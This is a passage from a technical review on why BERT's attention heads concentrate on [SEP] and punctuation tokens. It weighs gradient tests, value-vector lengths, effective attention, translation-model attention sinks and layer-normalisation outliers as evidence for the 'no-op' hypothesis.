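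The gradient has a simple form. A head's output for token $i$ is $o_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j$, so raising the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ by a small amount $t$ moves the output by $t\,v_j$. Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to $o_i$ (not the segment vector that had this letter earlier). Then

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}} = g \cdot v_j, \qquad g = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial o_i}$$

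*Gradient Dynamics of Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) derives this expression for a model with a single attention head. It also holds for BERT, where $g$ includes the effects of the output matrix, the residual connection and all later layers.

The weight $\alpha_{ij}$ does not appear on the right-hand side. Heavy attention to [SEP] therefore doesn't by itself make the gradient small, so the test adds something that the attention map does not already contain. The size of the gradient is

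$$|g \cdot v_j| = \lVert g\rVert\,\lVert v_j\rVert\,|\cos\theta|$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two vectors. It can be small because $v_j$ is short, because $v_j$ is nearly at right angles to $g$, or because $g$ is small.

The no-op proposal requires [SEP] to have a short value vector. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) shows that if a token gives all its attention to [SEP], the head adds nothing only if the value vector of [SEP] is zero. With less concentrated attention, the other tokens can cancel part of that vector. If [SEP] gets 90% of the attention and no other value vector is longer than 1, the value vector of [SEP] can be at most 0.11 long for the head to add nothing. At 60% the limit is 0.67, so a head that gives [SEP] just over half its attention could add nothing even if [SEP] has a fairly long value vector.

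If the value vector is instead at right angles to $g$, the head does change the token's representation, but in a direction that has no immediate effect on the masked-word loss. The test left out BERT's other training task, next-sentence prediction, which is where a summary of each segment would be most useful. If [SEP] supplied such a summary in a direction that doesn't affect masked-word prediction, its gradient in this test would still be small.

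A small $g$ means that nothing the head adds to token $i$ affects the loss much. But $g$ is the same for every token in a row, so a small $g$ lowers the gradients for [SEP] and ordinary words alike. It could explain part of a decline from one layer to the next, but not a gap between [SEP] and other tokens averaged over the same rows. The last layer is an extreme case, because $g$ is exactly zero in every row except those of the tokens BERT has to predict. In that layer, a head's output for a token affects only that token's final vector, and the masked-word loss uses only the final vectors of the tokens being predicted.

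### The weights are not free to change one at a time

The gradient for one attention weight measures the effect of changing that weight while all the others stay fixed. In a real head, each row of weights must sum to one, so reducing attention to [SEP] increases attention to other tokens.

Take a head whose output has only two dimensions, with $g = (0.3, -0.2)$, a value vector of $(0.02, -0.01)$ for [SEP] and one of $(1.0, 0.5)$ for a verb. The two gradients are

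$$g \cdot v_{\text{SEP}} = 0.006 + 0.002 = 0.008, \qquad g \cdot v_{\text{verb}} = 0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$$

Taking 0.1 of weight away from [SEP] and giving it to no other token would change the loss by only 0.0008. Moving that 0.1 to the verb changes it by about

$$0.1 \times (0.2 - 0.008) = 0.0192$$

which is 24 times as much. The change is positive, so the prediction gets worse. For this token, attending to [SEP] is useful because it keeps the verb's value vector out, even though [SEP] itself contributes almost nothing.

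More generally, if the weights in a row change by amounts $\Delta_j$ that sum to zero, the loss changes by about $\sum_j \Delta_j\,(g\cdot v_j)$, so only the differences between the gradients matter. If every token in the row had a gradient of 0.2, redistributing the attention would have almost no effect, even though each gradient would look large.

Changing how much [SEP] itself contributes therefore hardly matters, but the choice between attending to [SEP] and attending to another token does. The conclusion that attending more or less to [SEP] hardly matters is too broad because it ignores this difference. Rogers and colleagues repeat this conclusion when they write that [SEP]'s "importance for prediction drops" from layer 5. The ablation of BERT-large's vertical heads illustrates the difference, since removing them did far less damage than making their attention uniform.

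### The gradient for the score

Unlike the weights, the scores that enter the softmax can take any values. A gradient with respect to a score therefore includes what happens to the rest of the row. Let $s_{ik} = q_i\cdot k_k/8$ be the scaled score that token $i$ gives token $k$. Raising it changes every weight in the row:

$$\frac{\partial \alpha_{ij}}{\partial s_{ik}} = \alpha_{ij}(\delta_{jk} - \alpha_{ik})$$

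where $\delta_{jk}$ is 1 if $j = k$ and 0 otherwise. Multiplying by the gradient for each weight and adding up gives the result that Agarwal and colleagues derive:

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ik}} = \sum_j (g\cdot v_j)\,\alpha_{ij}(\delta_{jk}-\alpha_{ik}) = \alpha_{ik}\; g\cdot(v_k - o_i)$$

What counts is now how the value vector of token $k$ differs from the head's current output. That output already contains $v_k$ with weight $\alpha_{ik}$. Separating it out gives

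$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial s_{ik}} = \alpha_{ik}(1-\alpha_{ik})\; g\cdot(v_k - \bar v)$$

where $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors. As $\alpha_{ik}$ approaches one, the factor $1-\alpha_{ik}$ goes to zero and takes the gradient with it. The scores of the other tokens also lose their gradients, because their own weights go to zero.

If the row contains only [SEP] and the verb from the example, and $g$ stays the same, the gradients are:

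| Attention to [SEP] | Gradient for [SEP]'s weight | Gradient for the verb's weight | Gradient for [SEP]'s score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.008 | 0.2 | −0.048 |
| 90% | 0.008 | 0.2 | −0.017 |
| 99% | 0.008 | 0.2 | −0.0019 |
| 99.9% | 0.008 | 0.2 | −0.0002 |

The negative sign means that a higher score for [SEP] would reduce the loss. At 50%, the score gradient for [SEP] is six times the size of its weight gradient, because raising the score also takes attention away from the verb, which reduces the loss. At 99.9%, the score gradient is close to zero, although the two value vectors differ as much as before.

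*LASER* (2024) derives the same two-token case and treats the vanishing gradient as an obstacle to training. In a decoder with 2.2 billion parameters, about 80% of the attention weights were below 0.001, which means many scores in such a model have small gradients. *Echo* (2026) proves the corresponding result for the query vector with any number of tokens.

Clark and colleagues took gradients with respect to the attention weights, so this effect cannot explain their finding. It would be a serious problem if the test were repeated with scores, because a head that gave [SEP] nearly all its attention would have a tiny gradient even if [SEP] had a long and influential value vector.

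The gradient for the value vector behaves in the opposite way. It is $\sum_i \alpha_{ij}g_i$, where $g_i$ is the vector $g$ for row $i$, so it tends to grow as more tokens attend to token $j$. *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026) finds this gradient strongly amplified at the tokens that receive the most attention in two recent models. If [SEP] in BERT is similar, a slight change to its value vector would affect many tokens at once, but a slight change in how much they attend to it would not.

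### Small changes and large ones

All these gradients describe the effects of very small changes, but the no-op proposal concerns a large one, because a head may give nearly all of a token's attention to [SEP] or nearly all of it to a verb. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) gives a simple example of how the effects of small and large changes can differ. Let $F(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$. This function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ its gradient is zero, yet returning $x$ to 0 would lower $F$ by 1. BERT's loss is far more complicated, but it can also flatten out. In the worked example, moving 0.9 of the weight to the verb should raise the loss by about 0.17 if $g$ stays constant. In BERT, normalisation and the later layers would change $g$ as the weight moved.

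Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) show in *AtP* how much this can matter in practice. They wanted to know which parts of a decoder, Pythia-12B, affect a given prediction. The direct method is to replace one part's output with its output for another prompt and rerun the model. This is slow for millions of parts, so they estimated the effect from gradients. The estimates missed many important queries and keys. For many of these, the replacement changed the attention weights a lot, which suggests that the softmax had been in a flat region.

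Their correction recomputes the softmax with the new query or key, multiplies the actual change in each weight by its gradient, and adds up the results. This sharply reduced the number of misses. The same calculation gave 0.0192 for [SEP] and the verb, and it would be a better way to use the gradients that Clark and colleagues computed, though it requires deciding where [SEP]'s attention should go instead.

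Another way to check a gradient is to remove attention weights and see whether the output changes. *Is Attention Interpretable?*, which appeared in the same month as the BERT study, did this with 24 text classifiers, setting weights to zero one after another until the classifier's decision changed. Removing weights in order of gradient size often changed the decision with much less attention removed than starting with the largest weights. But in 14 of the 24 models, removing only the weight with the largest gradient changed the decision in fewer cases than removing only the largest weight. Gradients were thus a reasonable guide to which sets of weights mattered, but less reliable for individual weights.

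### Adding up gradients along a path

Clark and colleagues use only the plain gradient at the real input. They cite *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) for this measure, but that paper's own method, integrated gradients, is designed to avoid the problem with flat regions. It moves in a straight line from a neutral baseline to the real input and adds up the gradients along the way. The resulting scores sum to the difference in the model's output between the baseline and the real input.

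Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, applied the full method to BERT's attention weights. For a layer with attention weights $A$ and a model output $F$, the score of one weight is

$$\text{Attr}(\alpha_{ij}) = \alpha_{ij}\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(tA)}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}\,dt$$

They approximated the integral with 20 steps. At $t=0$ no token in the layer attends to anything, and at $t=1$ attention is normal.

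If the gradient stays constant along the path, the attribution is the attention weight times the gradient. In the worked example, [SEP] gets 90% of the attention and the verb gets 10%, and their attributions are 0.0072 and 0.02. [SEP]'s attribution is about a third of the verb's, even though it gets nine times as much attention. This is a harder test for the no-op proposal than the plain gradient, because heavy attention to [SEP] raises its attribution.

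In Hao and colleagues' example, [SEP] still scores low. They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI, in which the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For a pair that the model classed as a contradiction, one head had fairly large attention weights between [SEP] and other tokens, but these weights received little attribution. Most of the attribution went to the links between "don't" in one sentence and "I know" in the other. The example covers one head on one input, and the study reports no average for [SEP].

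Its pruning experiments are broader, though they concern whole heads. Removing heads in order of attribution changed accuracy more than removing them in order of average attention weight. With only the top 10% of heads by attribution left, the model still got about 60% of the MNLI examples right, compared with about 33% for guessing among the three answers. Choosing the heads by a simpler gradient measure gave about 40%. Attribution therefore seems to pick out attention that the model uses, which makes the low scores for [SEP] more credible.

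But the baseline is no attention at all, so the test cannot show whether the head would have done harm by attending to the verb instead of [SEP]. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020), which uses the same technique, describes it as simulating the removal of a head. A perfect no-op would score zero, and so would a token that the model could safely do without. *Timing-Aware and Interpretable Self-Attention for Event-Based Wearable Task Transition Detection* (2026) adds that the baseline should be a consistent neutral state, which is hard to arrange in a transformer because other heads and the residual connections stay active.

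*Telling BERT's full story* uses gradients to trace head outputs back to the input words in 1,800 MNLI examples and reaches the opposite conclusion, that BERT stores general context in [SEP] and that heads attending to [SEP] retrieve it. This is close to the summary hypothesis.

Two features of the method weaken this conclusion. First, the study divides the contributions to each output by their total, so they always sum to one. A head that adds almost nothing gets the same scores as one that adds a great deal in the same proportions. Second, the method differentiates a head's output with respect to the vectors of the tokens it attends to. Since $v_j = x_jW^V + b^V$, the main part of that derivative is $\alpha_{ij}W^V$, which depends on the attention weight but not on the length of $v_j$. The scores therefore cannot show when a value vector is short. This probably also explains why the scores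 within a head follow the attention weights so closely, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads. The result is better evidence that [SEP]'s vector is sensitive to the surrounding text than that heads take in much of that vector.

*Influence Patterns for Explaining Information Flow in BERT* (2020) followed gradients along individual paths through the network and found that a significant portion of information bypasses the attention heads via residual connections. This is consistent with many heads adding little, but it is not specific to [SEP].

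### The same idea in translation models

Machine translation researchers had already faced the problem that attention must go somewhere. In *Learning When to Attend for Neural Machine Translation*, Li and Zhu (2017) found that about a quarter of the words in 900 English translations had no counterpart in the Chinese source. They gave their model an extra item, called an attention sentinel, to attend to when no source word was relevant. This raised the model's score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, by 0.8 points. The model relied on the sentinel most often for words such as "the" and "to", and also for "states", which usually follows "united". The sentinel supplied a vector based on what the model had already translated, so it was not a true no-op.

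A year later, *Context-Aware Neural Machine Translation Learns Anaphora Resolution* (Voita, Serdyukov and colleagues, 2018) described an English–Russian system in which the words of a sentence could attend to the sentence before it. The model had no built-in sentinel, but it seemed to use the tokens marking the earlier sentence's beginning and end as one, since most of the attention went to them. The team hypothesized that the model had learned "to take no information from context by looking at uninformative tokens", which is essentially the no-op proposal, a year before the BERT study. Even "it", the word that drew most on the earlier sentence, gave only 38% of its attention to actual words there. The team did not test the hypothesis, and their model also had a learned gate that could shut out the earlier sentence, so it did not strictly need uninformative tokens to do so.

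Other papers reported similar attention but explained it differently or not at all. *An Analysis of Encoder Representations in Transformer-Based Machine Translation* (Raganato and Tiedemann, 2018) interpreted higher layers' attention to the end of the sentence as a sign that the model was looking for long-range dependencies. *From Balustrades to Pierre Vinken* (Mareček and Rosa, 2019) described heads that attended almost exclusively to the final punctuation mark but offered no reason for it.

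The most direct support from translation is *Attention Weights in Transformer NMT Fail Aligning Words Between Sequences* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2021), which studied how a German–English model attends to the source sentence as it writes the translation. For words that depended mainly on the translation so far, such as "gentlemen" after "ladies and", the model put much of its attention on the source's end-of-sentence token or final full stop. The value vector of the end-of-sentence token was almost zero in every head, so the source added very little at those points. In one of five training runs, the full stop took over this role. Ferrando and Costa-jussà presented the results as support for the no-op proposal. They measured the value vectors directly, whereas the gradient test combines them with $g$.

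*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) then found that, in almost every layer, attention to the end-of-sentence token was highly correlated with how much of each result came through the residual connection. The model therefore relied more on its own translation so far when it attended more to that token. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that the end-of-sentence token receives about 83% of the attention to the source in NLLB-200, a translation model for 200 languages, and also interprets this as a default no-op. These models use the token to ignore a separate source sentence, whereas a BERT head that attends to [SEP] ignores other words in the same input. The softmax constraint is the same in both cases, but the length of [SEP]'s value vectors has to be measured in BERT itself.

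## How much does a head take in when it attends to a delimiter?

A gradient can be small for several reasons, so the small gradients that Clark and colleagues found do not show how much [SEP] contributes to a head's output. Later researchers examined the contributions themselves by measuring their lengths as vectors, removing the part of the attention map that cancels out in the head's output, or tracing that output back to the input words.

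### The length of a contribution

If $f_j = v_jW^O$ is token $j$'s value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix, the head adds the following vector to token $i$:

$$u_i = \sum_{j=1}^{L}\alpha_{ij}f_j$$

In 2020, Kobayashi and colleagues measured the contribution of token $j$ by the length of its weighted vector, $\alpha_{ij}\lVert f_j\rVert$. If all the vectors $f_j$ in a head were equally long, this measure would be proportional to the attention weight. But in BERT-base, their lengths within a head typically vary by about 22% around the average, and in head 4 of layer 2 they range from 0.96 to 12.66. Most of this variation comes from the head's matrices, since layer normalisation keeps the vectors that enter a layer at fairly similar lengths.

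The team ran the pre-trained model on 992 of the Wikipedia segments that Clark and colleagues had used. The weights again showed heavy attention to [CLS], [SEP] and punctuation, but the contributions of these tokens were generally small. The weights and the vector lengths were also negatively correlated:

| Token attended to | Rank correlation between weight and vector length |
|---|---|
| [SEP] | −0.69 |
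| [CLS] | −0.34 |
| Periods and commas | −0.25 |
| All other tokens | −0.06 |

(An appendix describes these as correlations with the length of the *weighted* vector, which is probably a slip, since the main text and the captions refer to the unweighted one.)

A correlation of −0.69 means that where [SEP] gets a lot of attention, its vector tends to be short. Three heads with invented numbers show how the two can cancel:

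| Head | Weight on [SEP] | Length of [SEP]'s vector | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 5.0 | 0.50 |
| B | 50% | 1.2 | 0.60 |
| C | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |

Head C gives [SEP] nine times as much weight as head A does, but takes in slightly less from it. A smaller [SEP] vector can offset a larger weight when comparing different heads or inputs, but not when comparing the rows of one attention map. Within one map, [SEP]'s vector is the same for every token that attends to it, so a token that gives [SEP] twice as much attention takes in twice as much from it.

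Short vectors do limit what a head can add. *One Token Is Enough*, a paper on language models that produce text by diffusion, *One Token Is Enough* (2026), derives the limit from the triangle inequality:

$$\Big\lVert\sum_j \alpha_{ij}v_j\Big\rVert \;\le\; \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\lVert v_j\rVert$$

If a token in head C gives the remaining 10% of its attention to words whose vectors have length 6, the head's output can be at most 0.45 + 0.60 = 1.05 long. The output could be up to 6 long if all the attention went to those words.

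Kobayashi and colleagues took their result as support for the no-op proposal. The support is good but incomplete, because they added up the contributions within each category. A segment has two [SEP] tokens and more than a hundred ordinary ones, so [SEP] could have a small total and still contribute more per token than an average word.

Experiments on small models suggest that vector length is worth checking. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* trained models on tasks that required either doing nothing or passing one token's content to all the others. Heavy attention developed in both cases, but the attended token's value vector was close to zero only when the task was to do nothing. By that criterion, attention to [SEP] in BERT looks like a no-op. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* credits Bondarenko and colleagues (2023) with first identifying that heavy attention and near-zero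 values occur together in BERT, but Kobayashi and colleagues had reported short vectors for [SEP] three years earlier.

Kobayashi and colleagues tested the measure on translation, where people have marked which source word corresponds to which translated word. They used a German–English model to predict these pairs. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% when they chose the source word with the largest weight and 25.0% when they chose the one with the largest contribution. Much of the difference came from the end-of-sentence token, which, like [SEP], had large weights and short vectors.

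However, short vectors are only a small part of why attention changes BERT's tokens so little. In the 2021 study by Kobayashi and colleagues, the average share of other tokens fell from 97% to 19% in total. Accounting for vector lengths lowered it only to 85%. Including the residual connection then lowered it to 22%, because the vector that bypasses the heads is much longer than anything they add.

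### Frequent words have short vectors too

Delimiters are among the most frequent tokens in BERT's training text. Kobayashi and colleagues reconstructed that text and found that the period ranks 2nd in frequency, the comma 3rd, [SEP] 28th and [CLS] 50th in a vocabulary of about 30,000. They therefore asked whether all frequent tokens have short vectors.

The rank correlation between a token's frequency rank and its vector length, averaged over all 144 heads, was 0.75, so rarer tokens tend to have longer vectors. The correlation was still 0.69 without the special tokens, periods and commas, so the delimiters alone do not produce it. Attention weights had almost no correlation with frequency rank (0.06). BERT therefore seems to reduce the influence of common words through shorter vectors rather than lower attention weights. This makes sense for masked word prediction, where a nearby "the" gives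 little information about the missing word.

Frequency cannot fully explain [SEP]'s short vectors, because 27 tokens are more frequent than [SEP] and many of them are ordinary words. For ordinary tokens as a group, attention weight and vector length are nearly unrelated, so most common words have short vectors without attracting heavy attention. Delimiters differ in having both short vectors and heavy attention.

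In 2021, Kobayashi and colleagues found that frequent words in BERT-base take in relatively more from their context than rare words do. The effect was stronger in BERT-large, but absent or reversed in four smaller versions of BERT. The researchers did not report whether the link between frequency and vector length also disappears in the smaller models.

### Effective attention

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, started from a different observation, which is that several attention maps can produce exactly the same output. Let $A$ be the attention map and $V$ the matrix whose rows are the value vectors, so that the head's output is $AV$. The left null space of $V$ contains every set of weights $x$ for which $xV = 0$. Any row of $A$ can be split into a part in this null space and a part at right angles to it:

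$$A = A^{\parallel} + A^{\perp}, \qquad AV = A^{\parallel}V + A^{\perp}V = A^{\perp}V$$

The null-space part $A^{\parallel}$ has no effect on the output. Brunner and colleagues call the remainder, $A^{\perp}$, effective attention. It has the smallest sum of squares of any set of weights that gives the same output.

Suppose each value vector is a single number, 0.1 for [SEP] and 1 for a verb, and a token gives 90% of its attention to [SEP] and 10% to the verb. The output is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19. The effective attention weights, about 0.019 for [SEP] and 0.188 for the verb, produce the same output.

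| Measure | [SEP] | Verb |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Length of contribution | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Effective attention | 0.02 | 0.19 |

[SEP] has lost nearly all its weight, although it supplied almost half of the output. Effective attention lowers a token's weight when other tokens' value vectors could have supplied the same contribution with smaller weights overall, so it does not measure how much each token contributed.

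The split also depends on the length of the input. In the example, the two tokens have value vectors of one number each. If the vectors had two numbers each and were not parallel, no other weights would give the same output, and [SEP] would keep its 90% however short its vector was. BERT's value vectors have 64 numbers, so a null space must exist if the input has more than 64 tokens. Brunner and colleagues found that effective and ordinary attention were identical for inputs shorter than 64 tokens and diverged increasingly as the length rose to 128.

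On the long Wikipedia segments, the peaks of attention to [SEP] in the middle layers and to punctuation in layers 10 to 12 disappeared. Brunner and colleagues also examined one head in layer 4 on a passage about the children of military families. Ordinary attention fell mostly on [CLS], [SEP] and neighbouring words. In the effective map, the special tokens faded, and the largest weight away from the diagonal linked "make" to a "them" 48 positions away. They warned against drawing strong conclusions from a single example.

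Effective weights are harder to interpret than ordinary ones because they can be negative and need not sum to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) criticises the method for this reason. In *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*, Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) object that a head may be unable to produce many of the alternative maps that the null space allows, because it computes its scores from queries and keys of limited size. This weakens the claim that attention maps are not unique, but $A^{\parallel}V$ is still zero.

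### The reclassified maps

In *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021), Sun and Marasović tested the idea on more data. They fine-tuned BERT-base on five GLUE tasks, computed effective attention on the test sets, and sorted the standard and effective attention maps with Kovaleva and colleagues' image classifier. Vertical maps were less common with effective attention than with standard attention on every task, and block maps were much more common on four of the five.

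| Task | Vertical, ordinary | Vertical, effective | Block, ordinary | Block, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC | 31.8% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| STS-B | 35.5% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 36.0% |
| RTE | 27.9% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| QNLI | 27.9% | 5.1% | 4.7% | 29.3% |
| SST-2 | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 33.8% |

Sun and Marasović conclude that effective attention largely disregards [SEP] and is better for finding linguistic features. The direction of the change is consistent with Brunner and colleagues' averages, but the percentages are doubtful for several reasons.

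The "before" figures for RTE and QNLI, which describe ordinary attention, are identical in four of the five categories and differ slightly only in the block shares. Two different datasets are unlikely to agree this closely, so there is probably a printing error, and the figures for at least one of them may be wrong.

The classifier is another problem, because its developers trained it only on ordinary maps, whose weights lie between 0 and 1. Nobody labelled any effective maps to test it on. Removing a dark stripe leaves a fainter, more even map, which the classifier may label as a block even if the pattern doesn't follow the boundary between segments. It already labelled 38.5% of the ordinary maps for SST-2 as blocks, although SST-2's single-sentence inputs have no such boundary.

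Many of the inputs also seem too short for the method to change anything. Brunner and colleagues report that MRPC inputs range from 26 to 92 tokens and average fewer than 60. Kobayashi and colleagues report that SST-2 inputs average 25. Effective and ordinary maps should be the same for inputs this short, but on SST-2 the share of diagonal maps rose from 6.1% to 11.5%.

Padding could be the cause. Programs often pad short inputs to a fixed length with empty tokens, and Sun and Marasović define input length as the maximum length, which they set to 128. BERT gives padding no attention. But if the calculation included the padding's value vectors, a null space would exist even for a ten-word sentence, and effective attention could shift weight from [SEP] to the padding. They do not report whether this happened.

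### Tracing a head's output back to the words

Both vector length and effective attention treat [SEP] as a single source, but by the middle layers its vector may contain information from many words. *Telling BERT's full story* instead uses gradients to trace each head's output back to the original embeddings. It uses only inputs of up to 64 tokens, so that the attention maps contain no null-space part.

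Under this tracing, the vertical and diagonal patterns fade and come to resemble heterogeneous ones, though tokens near the diagonal still tend to contribute most. Block patterns last up to layer 4. These patterns were compared on randomly chosen examples, but the study also measured the mismatch between attention and traced contributions for all heads. The correlation between the two is below 0.5 for most heads after only four layers, and the median correlation is below 0.25 in the last four layers.

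The patterns fade because the tokens have already mixed. With the same gradient method, Brunner and colleagues found that a token's own embedding accounts for a median of 31% of the total after the first layer, 14% after the sixth and 11% after the last. A head in layer 8 that attends to the previous token therefore attends to a mixture of tokens, and a stripe at [SEP] reflects whatever [SEP] took in from earlier layers. Blocks last longer because the early layers mix tokens mostly within their own segment.

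The traced shares can show where a contribution's content came from, but not whether the contribution was large enough to matter, for the reasons given with the gradient test.

### Why the results for [CLS] disagree

Vector lengths and effective attention both make [SEP] look less important, but they give different results for [CLS]. Using vector lengths, Kobayashi and colleagues found that [CLS], like [SEP], contributed little. Sun and Marasović found that attention to [CLS] was about the same in effective and ordinary attention maps, contrary to the single example given by Brunner and colleagues. They first saw this in attention from [CLS] to itself in the final layer, then checked attention to [CLS] from other tokens in every layer.

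Both results could be correct. Effective attention removes weight from [CLS] only if other tokens' value vectors could replace what it supplies. If the [CLS] vector is short but points in a direction that no other token covers, [CLS] keeps its weight even though its contribution, measured by length, is small. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation on BERT, and Sun and Marasović left a formal comparison of the two methods to future work.

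The experiments also differ in that Kobayashi and colleagues used pre-trained BERT on long Wikipedia segments, while Sun and Marasović used fine-tuned models on mostly shorter inputs. Fine-tuning trains the model to predict from the final vector at [CLS], which could change what [CLS] supplies to other tokens. Pre-training also uses [CLS], for next-sentence prediction, although Sun and Marasović associate pre-training with [SEP] and [CLS] only with fine-tuning. They compared ordinary and effective attention visually, using heat maps with different colour scales, so two cells that look alike may have different weights.

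### Short vectors still have a direction

The lengths of the contributions also don't show whether they reinforce or oppose each other. Suppose the value vectors of the ordinary words average to a vector of length 1, and [SEP]'s value vector has length 0.2 and points the opposite way. If a token gives [SEP] five sixths of its attention, [SEP] and the words each contribute a vector of length about 0.17, and the two cancel, so the head adds nothing. If [SEP] got all the attention, the head would add a vector of length 0.2. The no-op here depends on what [SEP] contributes, and setting [SEP]'s vector to zero would make the head's output larger.

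Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, included direction by measuring how far each contribution points along the total. For a single head, the share of token $j$ is

$$c_{ij} = \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\lVert f_j\rVert}{\lVert u_i\rVert}\,\cos(u_i, f_j)$$

These shares sum to one, and a token that opposes the output has a negative share. The study covers only decoders, in which the first token of the text usually gets the most attention. In LLaMA-3.1-8B, that token gets 71% of the attention on average but supplies 14% of the layer's attention output. In the 1-billion-parameter LLaMA, it gets 63% and supplies 24%.

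The first token's value vector was short in these models, but it pointed slightly away from the other tokens' value vectors, with an average cosine of about −0.2. Those other vectors had an average cosine of about +0.2 with each other. When Cunningham and Muça Cirone gradually shrank the first token's value vector to zero in layers 2 to 30, the model's predictions became steadily worse. They suggest that the vector cancels the small contributions that build up from many weakly attended words.

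Two other papers support parts of this account. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) examined five open models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families. The first token's value vector was typically 5% to 30% as long as the median one in the same head, and again pointed slightly away from the rest. *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs* (2026) argues that such a vector acts as a shared bias, because nearly every token attends to it and receives almost the same addition. Rotating the heads' outputs towards that vector improved the models' performance.

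The same could be true of [SEP], since BERT's heads also add up weighted value vectors. The lengths that Kobayashi and colleagues measured fit both a [SEP] vector that does nothing and one that cancels part of what the other tokens supply. The angles between [SEP]'s value vectors and those of ordinary words would help distinguish the two cases, and anyone can compute them from BERT's published weights.

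## Why does training produce attention to delimiters, and can a changed architecture remove it?

A head can attend to [SEP] and add little because [SEP] has short value vectors. That does not explain why heads attend to [SEP] rather than to "the", or why BERT also has unusually large activations at [SEP]. The most detailed explanation, from a 2023 paper, traces the large activations to the softmax. The paper tests this by changing the attention formula, and developers of large language models have since adopted similar changes.

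### Why these tokens?

Clark and colleagues suggested two possible reasons why BERT attends heavily to delimiters and punctuation, but did not test them. [CLS] and [SEP] occur in every input and the training program never masks them, so they are always available. The program does sometimes mask periods and commas, but these are the most common tokens in the training text apart from "the".

Frequency cannot be the whole reason, because common words such as "the" do not attract heavy attention.

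Puccetti and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They trained three copies of BERT-medium, a smaller BERT, from the same starting weights on differently prepared text, then measured each model's accuracy on MNLI with and without its outlier dimensions.

| Training text | Accuracy, intact | Accuracy without the most damaging outlier dimension |
|---|---|---|
| [SEP] after every sentence | 79.6% | 66.9% |
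| [SEP] only after every 256 tokens | 79.2% | 47.4% |
| [SEP] after every sentence, many common words swapped for rare ones | 76.8% | 74.4% |

Making common words less common almost removed the model's dependence on outliers. Puccetti and colleagues conclude that the frequency distribution contributes to the outliers and that [SEP] is part of the effect. The middle row fits this conclusion poorly, because that text contains about a tenth as many [SEP] tokens, yet the model depends more on its outlier. The researchers suggest that a model with a single important outlier relies on it more heavily. The third model was also worse overall, which could account for some of the difference.

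This experiment measured outliers rather than attention. The two are related in BERT-base, where tokens with large values in the outlier dimensions tend to receive more attention from the whole input, except in the first and last layers. But Puccetti and colleagues leave open whether [SEP] matters because of its special role or only because it is frequent. Nobody seems to have tested the other half of the suggestion by training a BERT in which [SEP] is sometimes masked or missing.

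In *Sparse attention 5*, a January 2026 blog post, Liu studied the question in a model consisting of a single attention layer. The training program drew each token at random from a fixed frequency distribution, so earlier tokens were useless for predicting the next one. When every sequence began with a start token, much of the attention went to that token and some went to frequent tokens. Without a start token, attention went to frequent tokens. These results match both of Clark and colleagues' reasons. However, the learned vectors of rare tokens were closer to the start token's vector than those of frequent tokens were, from which Liu infers that rare tokens attract more attention. The post shows attention maps for a few sequences and no averages, so its evidence is not conclusive.

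Tokens other than delimiters can also attract this attention. In a vision transformer, Bondarenko and colleagues found heads that gave most of their attention to uninformative image patches, often in the background. These patches differ from image to image, but like [SEP] they carry little information, so the model loses little if their value vectors are small.

### From doing nothing to very large activations

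Bondarenko and colleagues start from the no-op, in which a head adds nothing by putting almost all its attention weight on delimiters. To do this, the head must give delimiters much higher scores than all other tokens.

Suppose the two [SEP] tokens in a 128-token input have equal scores and the other 126 tokens all have the same lower score. If $\varepsilon$ is the total weight left for those 126 tokens, the gap between the scaled scores is

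$$\Delta = \ln\left(63\cdot\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

| Weight left for the other 126 tokens | Gap in scaled scores | Gap before dividing by 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1 | 33 |
| 10% | 6.3 | 51 |
| 1% | 8.7 | 70 |
| 0.1% | 11.0 | 88 |
| 0.01% | 13.4 | 107 |

Each tenfold reduction in the remaining weight adds about 2.3 to the gap, and a weight of exactly zero would need an infinite gap.

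Such a gap requires the vector at [SEP] to be very different from the others when it reaches the head, but layer normalisation limits how different it can be. Suppose 767 of a vector's 768 numbers have mean 0 and variance 1, and the last is an outlier. Before the learned rescaling, normalisation reduces an outlier of 10 to 9.4, one of 30 to 20.3, and one of 100 to 26.7. No outlier can exceed 27.7 at this point. The feed-forward network in the previous layer therefore has to produce a very large value to get a moderately large one after normalisation.

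By the same arithmetic, making an already large outlier larger barely increases its normalised value. Raising it from 100 to 735 adds only 1.0, but shrinks the token's other 767 normalised values about sevenfold, which would make the vectors of different [SEP] tokens more alike.

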